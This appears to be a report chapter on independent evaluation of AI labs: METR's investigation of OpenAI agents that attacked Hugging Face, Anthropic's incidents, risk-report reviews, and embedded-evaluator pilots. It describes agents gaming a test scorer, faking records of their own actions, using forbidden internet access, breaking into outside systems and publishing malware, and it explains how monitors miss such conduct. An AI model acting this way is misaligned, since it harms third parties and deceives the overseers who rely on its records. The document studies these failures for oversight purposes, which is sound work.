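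The larger set changed the findings. The team learned only on the third visit that some agents had faked parts of the record of their own actions, in at least 96 transcripts, or about 7%. All the fakes the team found were small experiments, and the agents' reasoning suggested that they wanted to fool the test's automated scorer, not people. On August 3 the team had offered to go ahead with the smaller set if the report described the gaps, and OpenAI had at first accepted. A report based on the smaller set could easily have missed the faked records.

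Three people could not have read all the transcripts, many of which ran to millions of tokens (words or parts of words). If the average were only one million tokens, one person reading 250 words a minute would need more than 30 years of full-time work to read them all. So the team had GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading, although the same model had taken part in the attack.

Sol made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time, including missing a large amount of data for an early chart. It also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. One agent had labeled a malicious change to Hugging Face's code as harmless diagnostics, and Sol's summary didn't make clear that the label was deceptive. Wijk and colleagues didn't catch Sol lying, but they doubt they would have noticed if it had. Having an unrelated model read a sample of the transcripts would have been a useful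 check. OpenAI might not have wanted to send its transcripts to a competitor, but it could have run an open model on its own computers.

### What the outsiders established

Hugging Face had counted about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days, but that count doesn't show how many agents were responsible. OpenAI had described the message board at a security conference on August 5. The investigation added that roughly 1,200 agents used the board to send more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

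Of 533 agents already active on the board when the attack began, over 90% took part, although they often acknowledged in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. The team searched for agents that tried to warn a human and found none, though between three and six briefly considered it.

Accounts of the agents' motive differ. In late July, Fortune (2026) reported that the agents had broken into Hugging Face to look for the test's answers. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents had worked out how to produce the answers within hours of starting the board. But the agents believed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the answers, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version had no such check, so the agents could have submitted the answers and passed.

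OpenAI could help prevent a repeat by hiding the answers better if the agents were after answers. But if they were trying to get around a check on cheating, stricter checks might give later agents more reason to attack the scorer. The evidence for the second explanation is fairly good because it comes from many agents' messages as well as their private reasoning, though Sol selected and summarized much of it.

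### What only OpenAI has examined

OpenAI published its own technical report on the same day, which still says that the agents looked for solutions online. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a shorter post released alongside it, is closer to the outsiders' account. It says that many agents kept attacking after they had the right answer.

OpenAI's report covers much that the outside team could not. Agents had begun leaving each other messages during training in May. Late that month, an internal team noticed some of this activity, along with forbidden internet access. On June 27, a security alert led staff to the test the agents were taking, but the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop it. After the agents' activity caused an outage in early July, OpenAI fixed the weakness it had found and restarted the tests on July 7. The people leading the response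 didn't know how significant the agents' message board was. OpenAI acknowledges that some of these signals could have led it to act earlier.

The report also offers causes for the cheating. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. The outside team likewise concluded that impossible tasks had pushed agents toward cheating.

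OpenAI examined its training to explain why the agents responded to impossible tasks by breaking into other companies' systems. It found that training had sometimes rewarded models for cheating and for using tools they weren't supposed to use, and that such behavior became more common during a training run that contributed to the internal model. OpenAI also thinks that teaching models to cooperate through an approved tool led them to improvise their own channels. These explanations are plausible, but they rest on training records that no outsider has reported examining. Wijk and colleagues didn't see OpenAI's report before it came out, and checking its claims was not part of their task.

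The same goes for the fixes. OpenAI says that the system it now uses to monitor models' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But it also says that it used hindsight to make its monitors better at detecting this kind of behavior. A monitor adjusted to recognize one incident should do well on that incident, so this result is weak evidence that it would catch the next one. An alert also helps only if somebody acts on it, and in June somebody received one and let the test continue. OpenAI now expects staff to pause an activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. To judge whether this works, an outsider would need records of later alerts and how staff responded.

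### How independent it was

METR published a proposal for investigating such incidents on July 28, the day before it reached its agreement with OpenAI. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* describes the access METR asked for, and the table compares it with what the team received.

| What METR proposed | What the team had at OpenAI |
|---|---|
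| Running every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the model behind about 95% of the agents |
| Complete transcripts, or the environments to reconstruct events | About 1,300 transcripts, nearly complete for the message board from July 7 to 13 |
| Interviews with staff | Detailed conversations with nine researchers |
| Searching training data for similar behavior | Outside the agreed questions |
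| Retraining without parts of the data to see what changes | Outside the agreed questions |
| Weeks or months for a full investigation | Six days on site, plus writing time |

This was one of the narrower first investigations METR had allowed for, which would establish basic facts quickly. It answered most of the questions about what happened, and the missing items are mainly those needed to explain why it happened.

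Critics argued that nobody should call the result independent. OpenAI chose the dates, agreed to the questions, supplied the data and could cut the text. It could also decline to invite the same people next time. Some thought that the team should have withdrawn, or that the law should require companies to admit investigators after a serious incident.

The investigators acknowledged that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that knowing this affected their judgment when drafting, editing and agreeing to redactions. They stand by their conclusions. They also praised OpenAI for answering questions openly and sharing over a thousand unredacted transcripts during a busy period. OpenAI describes the work as an independent investigation. It had told the team that assembling everything they first requested would take substantially longer, and it later supplied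 most of that material.

The critics are right about the terms, but the report is better than those terms suggest. It contradicts OpenAI's account of the motive and describes its own gaps in detail, and the investigation led OpenAI to collect evidence it had not yet put together. If the team had withdrawn, the public would have had only OpenAI's version. But all of this depended on OpenAI's goodwill. A company with more to hide could offer the same terms and then not invite anyone back after the first two days. Evaluators already embedded in a company when something goes wrong would at least not have to wait for an invitation.

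### Anthropic's four incidents

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026), published on July 30, reported three incidents among 141,006 test runs. Anthropic's Claude models had been told that they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open, and the models broke into the systems of three organizations. The two that Anthropic had managed to contact hadn't noticed, so without the company's search, outsiders would have had nothing to investigate.

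In August, staff assembling transcripts for METR found a set that the search had missed. It included a fourth incident, from January 2026, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had also broken into an outside system. Preparing for METR's review had therefore improved the evidence before METR examined any of it. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious.

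Anthropic also changed its mind about the cause. In July it had called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment, because the models' reasoning repeatedly described the real internet as a simulation. In September it wrote that it should not have relied so heavily on what Claude said it believed. The most serious case involved Claude Mythos 5, which had published malicious software that 15 real systems installed. Researchers restarted the model from points in the transcript and edited the evidence it saw. Making it clearer that the internet was real barely changed what the model did, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The researchers could not have learned this from the transcript alone. They had to run the model, which the team at OpenAI could not do with the model that mattered most.

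Even with full access, Anthropic could not identify a single root cause in training. It also found that one of its new monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat everything as simulated. This is a reason to be cautious about OpenAI's claim about its own monitors, and about any investigation that relies on one model to read another's reasoning. Anthropic released the Mythos 5 transcript, so outsiders can check at least that part of its analysis.

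METR's investigation covers all four incidents. Anthropic and METR had signed an extendable eight-week agreement by September 9, when Anthropic published its reassessment. The agreement allows METR to see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and allows Anthropic employees to share confidential information with METR. In July, Anthropic had said they were also discussing letting METR run the models. When Anthropic announced the agreement, METR had not yet reported any findings, and Anthropic had made only a preliminary assessment of the fourth incident.

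## Risk reports and embedded evaluators: what unpublished evidence changed

The laws on frontier AI (the most capable models) require developers to publish some safety information and send more of it to officials, but they don't give independent evaluators a right to enter a company. METR can examine Anthropic's incidents because the two organizations signed an agreement, and the team that went to OpenAI needed an invitation. METR has also read unpublished evidence behind several of Anthropic's safety claims, and its reviews show how much that evidence changed an outsider's view.

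### What the law makes developers disclose

California's SB 53 became law in September 2025. Most of its duties apply to companies that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and train models with over 10^26 computing operations. New York's RAISE Act, signed that December, largely follows SB 53. The table compares both laws with the EU's voluntary code of practice.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | EU code of practice |
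|---|---|---|---|
| What the public sees | A safety framework, and a report on each new model that summarizes its risk assessment | Much the same | Summaries of the framework and model reports, where needed to assess or reduce serious risks |
| What only officials see | Incident reports, and summaries of the risks from internal use | Much the same | The full framework, a full report on each model, and incident reports |
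| Time to report an incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if it threatens imminent death or serious injury | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| What the company may redact | Trade secrets, and details that affect cybersecurity, public safety or national security | Much the same | In public summaries, sensitive commercial information and details that would weaken safeguards |
| Status in early December 2026 | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect on January 1, 2027 | Voluntary, but the Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act duties behind it since August 2026 |

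Under the European code, a developer has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five to report a serious security breach such as stolen weights, and ten to report a death.

California's definition of an incident is narrow. It covers deaths and injuries from stolen weights or from a loss of control, and harm from a catastrophe. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The intrusion at Hugging Face apparently injured nobody, so whether it had to be reported would probably have depended on the deception rule. Lawyers could argue over whether that rule applied.

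The public learns little from what officials receive. California exempts incident reports from its public records law, and from 2027 the state's emergency services office will publish only anonymized information about them, once a year. Developers also send that office summaries of risk from internal use, every three months unless they propose another reasonable schedule. A developer must say how much outside evaluators took part in its assessments, but it doesn't have to use any. The European Commission can appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf, the closest any of these laws comes to compulsory access for outsiders.

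SB 53 also requires a company to follow its published safety framework, but the company writes the framework itself. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) relays a complaint from Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, that Anthropic wrote a weaker framework for legal compliance alongside its main safety policy. According to Calvin, the weaker framework has no binding provisions on how the company uses models internally. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied that the company needed flexibility. That is reasonable for a company to want, but internal use is the hardest thing for outsiders to observe. Significant parts of the state laws may not last, since Anthropic has shared a draft federal bill with Congress that would override them.

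### The August risk report

Anthropic publishes much more than these laws require. Its *Risk Report* (2026), released in August, is 186 pages long and covers three dangers: misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend), AI that automates research, and chemical and biological weapons.

Anthropic's argument about misalignment resembles the safety cases that California now asks of robotaxi companies. Anthropic claims that its models are probably not very good at acting covertly, and that the misalignment it already knows about would do little harm. It considers severe hidden misalignment unlikely, and expects monitoring and other safeguards to stop most of the harm that could still arise. It acknowledges that the models might be better at hiding their abilities, or more aware of being tested, than it believes.

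Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as very low in February and raised it to low in August. It also disclosed that for 11 months, until April 2026, the filters meant to stop models from helping with biological weapons did not run on contractors' chats. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* argues that this disclosure was more serious, but that most coverage overlooked it and focused on the changed rating. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* highlights other admissions, including that agents with access to sensitive resources ran unmonitored and that a production training run trained a model directly on misaligned behavior.

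An outside tester would have had almost no chance of finding any of this. A company that cared only about looking safe would have left it out, so the admissions are a reason to take the rest of the report more seriously. But they don't show whether the report's evidence supports its conclusions, and the public version omits some of that evidence.

### What the withheld examples changed

METR has reviewed several of these reports with access to unpublished material. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic supplied both redacted and unredacted drafts. A reviewer with both can judge whether the redacted passages matter, which a public reader can't do.

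Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed one section of the August report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on October 20. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version and describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but it redacted nothing, and METR made only minor changes in response to the company's feedback.

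Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They put less weight on the alignment training and safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

METR therefore accepted the conclusion while doubting much of the argument for it. Those doubts matter more for future models than for the ones in the report. If the current models are safe mainly because they aren't capable enough to do great harm, more capable ones may not be safe. Good monitoring would give some protection even then.

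The internal version also contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one. These led Jurkovic and colleagues to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who had read only the public report could have reached the right overall rating but would have trusted the monitoring too much. Readers of the published review can tell that they should trust the monitoring less, but not how much less.

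Anthropic had a veto over the review and still let a fairly critical document appear uncut, which counts in its favor. But the veto means the public can't infer much from the absence of harsher reviews.

### Two reviews of automated research

By automating research, AI could speed up the development of more powerful AI, or of other dangerous technology, faster than people can make it safe. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the February report's claim that there was very low catastrophic risk from Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, automating research in any field. Anthropic's evidence included a survey of people who had used the model.

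METR found that the survey provided little evidence about the level of risk. The sample was small, the answer options were coarse, and earlier METR research had shown that people answer such questions inaccurately. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

Suppose 15 employees answered, and all of them said the model couldn't do a researcher's job. By the exact formula behind the rule of three, up to 18% of a large group of similar employees might still say that it could. If one of the 15 had left the question blank and been counted as a no, the limit would rise only to 19%. The miscount would matter much less than the small sample, but a reader who saw only the summary of the results could not have noticed the error.

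METR would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion if it had relied only on the evidence in the report. It agreed because, since the model's release, its own tests had indicated that the model couldn't do research in key fields, and nobody had publicly reported that the model had automated one. In this case, outside tests and experience supported Anthropic's conclusion better than the evidence Anthropic had chosen to present.

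METR also criticized the report for ignoring the possibility that AI could substantially speed up AI research before automating all of it. Six months later, METR investigated that question with much better access. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, drew on the private version of the August report and extensive other unpublished data. METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk was low, this time for the models Anthropic had on July 15, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

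An early warning threshold is meant to give a company time to prepare before the danger is serious. The company and its reviewer can therefore agree about the danger in July and still disagree about whether the models had crossed the threshold. That disagreement matters because if the models had crossed it unnoticed, Anthropic would have had less time to prepare than it thought.

Readers can't check METR's reasoning very well because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative about risk, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said the redactions were meant to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and a list of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

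Redactions had mattered much less in METR's study of four companies in February and March. METR could say that, except where noted, nothing it had to leave out was important to its conclusions.

Much of the evidence missing from the November assessment has more than one plausible interpretation, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to interpret it. A second opinion is most useful for evidence like this, but nobody outside the two organizations can give one. A second evaluator with the same access could provide it without Anthropic publishing anything.

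METR agreed with Anthropic's overall rating in all three 2026 reviews. It disagreed about the survey, the monitoring and the warning threshold, which the public would need to rely on when the company issues its next rating.

### METR's staff inside Anthropic

An embedded evaluator works inside a company for weeks or months instead of reviewing a finished report. In September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to giving such evaluators ongoing, "employee-like" access, and called on other frontier companies to do the same. The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both its models and how it trains them.

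Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that a METR team had started work. *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the six employees have company equipment and workspace and can use internal tools. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) notes that Anthropic can't veto what they publish. Anthropic can require redactions, which it says will be narrow. Its other evaluators, including the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, have less access and more limited rights to publish.

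Removing the veto improves on the terms of the October 20 review. How much the public gains will depend on whether the redactions are as narrow as promised. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the November assessment, and the public did not see most of the best evidence.

### Four pilots at OpenAI

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised on September 12 that the company would also give independent evaluators employee-like access. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, names four organizations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI can redact confidential information from their reports and ask them to delay publication.

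Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a four-month study of whether models try to subvert the controls on themselves or their successors. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a shorter project on whether OpenAI's internal alignment tests capture behavior such as deception. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) describes what METR and Goodfire will do.

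| Evaluator | Team or duration | What it will examine | Terms on publishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Six people for four months | Whether models subvert controls during training, tests and internal use, and whether OpenAI would notice | Two public reports; OpenAI can't redact a finding just because it is unfavorable |
| METR | Two planned assessments | Misaligned behavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, then its monitoring | OpenAI's general terms |
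| Transluce | Six weeks from early December | The quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | Nothing about models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire | Interpretability researchers | What happens inside models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, with some findings made public |

The rule about internal models seriously limits what the public can learn. Transluce will have access to at least one such model, and its complete findings will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, but it can't publish any results about that model. Most of the agents in the Hugging Face attack ran on an internal model, so under these terms the public might have learned nothing about that model's behavior.

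Under an unusual rule, Apollo can publish what an employee mentions in conversation, such as that a monitor was switched off for a week, only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, for example from logs. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how that limits its conclusions.

The rule lets OpenAI delay or block a finding when the only evidence is an employee's statement, and employees often know about problems that were never logged. There is still a case for checking what employees say, because even well-placed people can be wrong. Boeing's chief project engineer, for example, didn't know that MCAS relied on one sensor.

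### The right to describe one's own limits

Apollo calls its permission to explain the conditions of its work "meta-transparency" and treats it as an essential part of the agreement. Transluce will also report which access it requested, which requests OpenAI declined, and how this affected its conclusions. It will document its working conditions using AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum that sets minimum operating conditions for outside evaluations.

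Such rights don't require the developer to reveal trade secrets, and they make a report much easier to interpret. A finding of no deception is stronger evidence if the evaluators saw everything they asked for than if OpenAI refused them half of it. A common standard should also help readers compare the conditions under which different evaluators worked.

A minimum standard doesn't force a developer to meet it, and a report can fully disclose that access was too narrow without fixing the problem. Transluce can take a disagreement to OpenAI's executives and then to the board committee, but OpenAI still decides what Transluce sees. OpenAI must also approve the staff Transluce sends. Screening them for security risks and conflicts of interest is sensible, but OpenAI could in principle use the same power to keep out a persistent critic.

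### Whether OpenAI kept its promise

Transluce writes that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz welcomes the pilots because OpenAI started them voluntarily, and he thinks it chose credible partners. But he concludes that the pilots fall short of Altman's pledge, which the announcement doesn't mention. OpenAI presented the pilots as meeting its commitments under a White House accord, and Mowshowitz finds that claim plausible.

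In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complains that only two of the four organizations seem to be allowed to talk to employees and that none can read Slack, where staff discuss their work. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

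OpenAI told NPR that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that the company expects to deepen the relationships. It also said assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the assessors would get some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use.

The critics are right about the pledge. Access to informal conversations could be especially valuable to evaluators. Before the Hugging Face attack, people at OpenAI had noticed several warning signs. An evaluator who could read internal discussions might have connected them, but one who could speak only to approved researchers about selected tests would have been less likely to do so.

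A narrow assessment can still be good if its question is also narrow. Within the chosen training run, METR can set its own priorities and sample model versions from different stages.

Goodfire is less clearly an outside check. Mowshowitz thinks its work looks like contract work, since the main audience is OpenAI's own researchers. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Goodfire's work may make OpenAI's models safer, but the public should expect less independent judgment from it.

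### Why testing the finished model is not enough

Until recently, outside evaluators usually tested the final version of a model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why such testing misses important risks.

Tests of a finished model can miss risks for three reasons. First, a company may use a model internally long before releasing it, and a misaligned model could do harm during that time, for example by corrupting the training of its successor. Second, much of the risk depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of a model and what staff do about a warning. Outsiders can't learn about these procedures by examining the model. Third, tests are subject to evaluation awareness, meaning that a model may recognize it is being tested and behave differently.

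The Hugging Face incident supports the first two reasons well. It involved an unreleased model, so even a perfect test of the finished product would have come too late, and an alert didn't lead staff to stop the test.

Access during training also rests on an uncertain assumption, that an earlier version of a model is easier to catch than the finished one. Apollo Research argues that a scheming model, one that secretly pursues a harmful goal, escapes detection only if it hides its actions competently and its reasoning is hard to read. An earlier version might be easier to catch because it is still clumsy or still writes its plans down. If a model can't be caught at any stage, checks during training won't help either. How much easier detection is during training is unknown, but the pilot should provide some evidence.

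Embedding evaluators also won't help if they see a warning and misjudge it, as OpenAI's own employees did. Outsiders have less reason to keep a test running on schedule, but they know less about what is normal inside the company.

### Publishing evidence as well as judgments

Access doesn't guarantee a sound conclusion. EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said repeatable tests and evaluators' expertise also matter.

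In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators at OpenAI, doubts that it makes sense yet to "verify" or "audit" companies' safety claims, because most are too vague to verify or disprove. Researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model would try to escape human control. Cotra therefore wants evaluators to investigate as scientists do, and to publish as much of their evidence as possible so that others can judge it.

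One practical argument for publication is that companies find it legally and socially difficult to share details with competitors in private, so they learn about each other's safety methods from published work. Outside scientists also need the evidence to help set standards, and they have less to gain than the companies from moving quickly. Publication also lets readers judge the evaluators, which would make it harder for a company to pick a friendly one.

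The November assessment shows how hard this is. Anthropic has a plausible reason for its redactions, because evidence of how AI speeds up research could help a competitor go faster, which many people who worry about AI safety don't want. That reason applies less well to evidence about monitoring. Examples of monitoring failures would rarely help a competitor build a stronger model, though they might help someone evade the monitor. A company could publish them after fixing the weakness, as software companies do with security flaws.

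### Dependence on the host

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR is not a meaningful check because it isn't independent enough, has too few people, and has no authority that Anthropic can't take away.

METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research center that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that the rules for accountants would probably disqualify METR from auditing Anthropic. Anthropic's own criteria are mostly about money and operations. It says evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally.

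The ties could make a reviewer more lenient without any intention to mislead. METR's published criticism of Anthropic's survey, monitoring and warning threshold is some evidence against such leniency. Cotra's remedy of letting readers examine the evidence themselves would provide more, but only where the company doesn't redact that evidence.

Gyges also has a good point about staffing, since METR has six people at Anthropic, far fewer than the FAA had for supervising Boeing. A small team can investigate a few questions well, but it can't watch everything a large company does.

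The strongest objection is that embedded evaluators lack authority. Amodei compared them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but those supervisors have legal powers. California could stop Volkswagen from selling its new diesels and Cruise from running driverless cars. METR can publish a critical report, but it can't halt a training run or a release. The White House accord commits Anthropic to working with independent auditors or evaluators, but Anthropic could dismiss METR and still meet that commitment by choosing somebody else.
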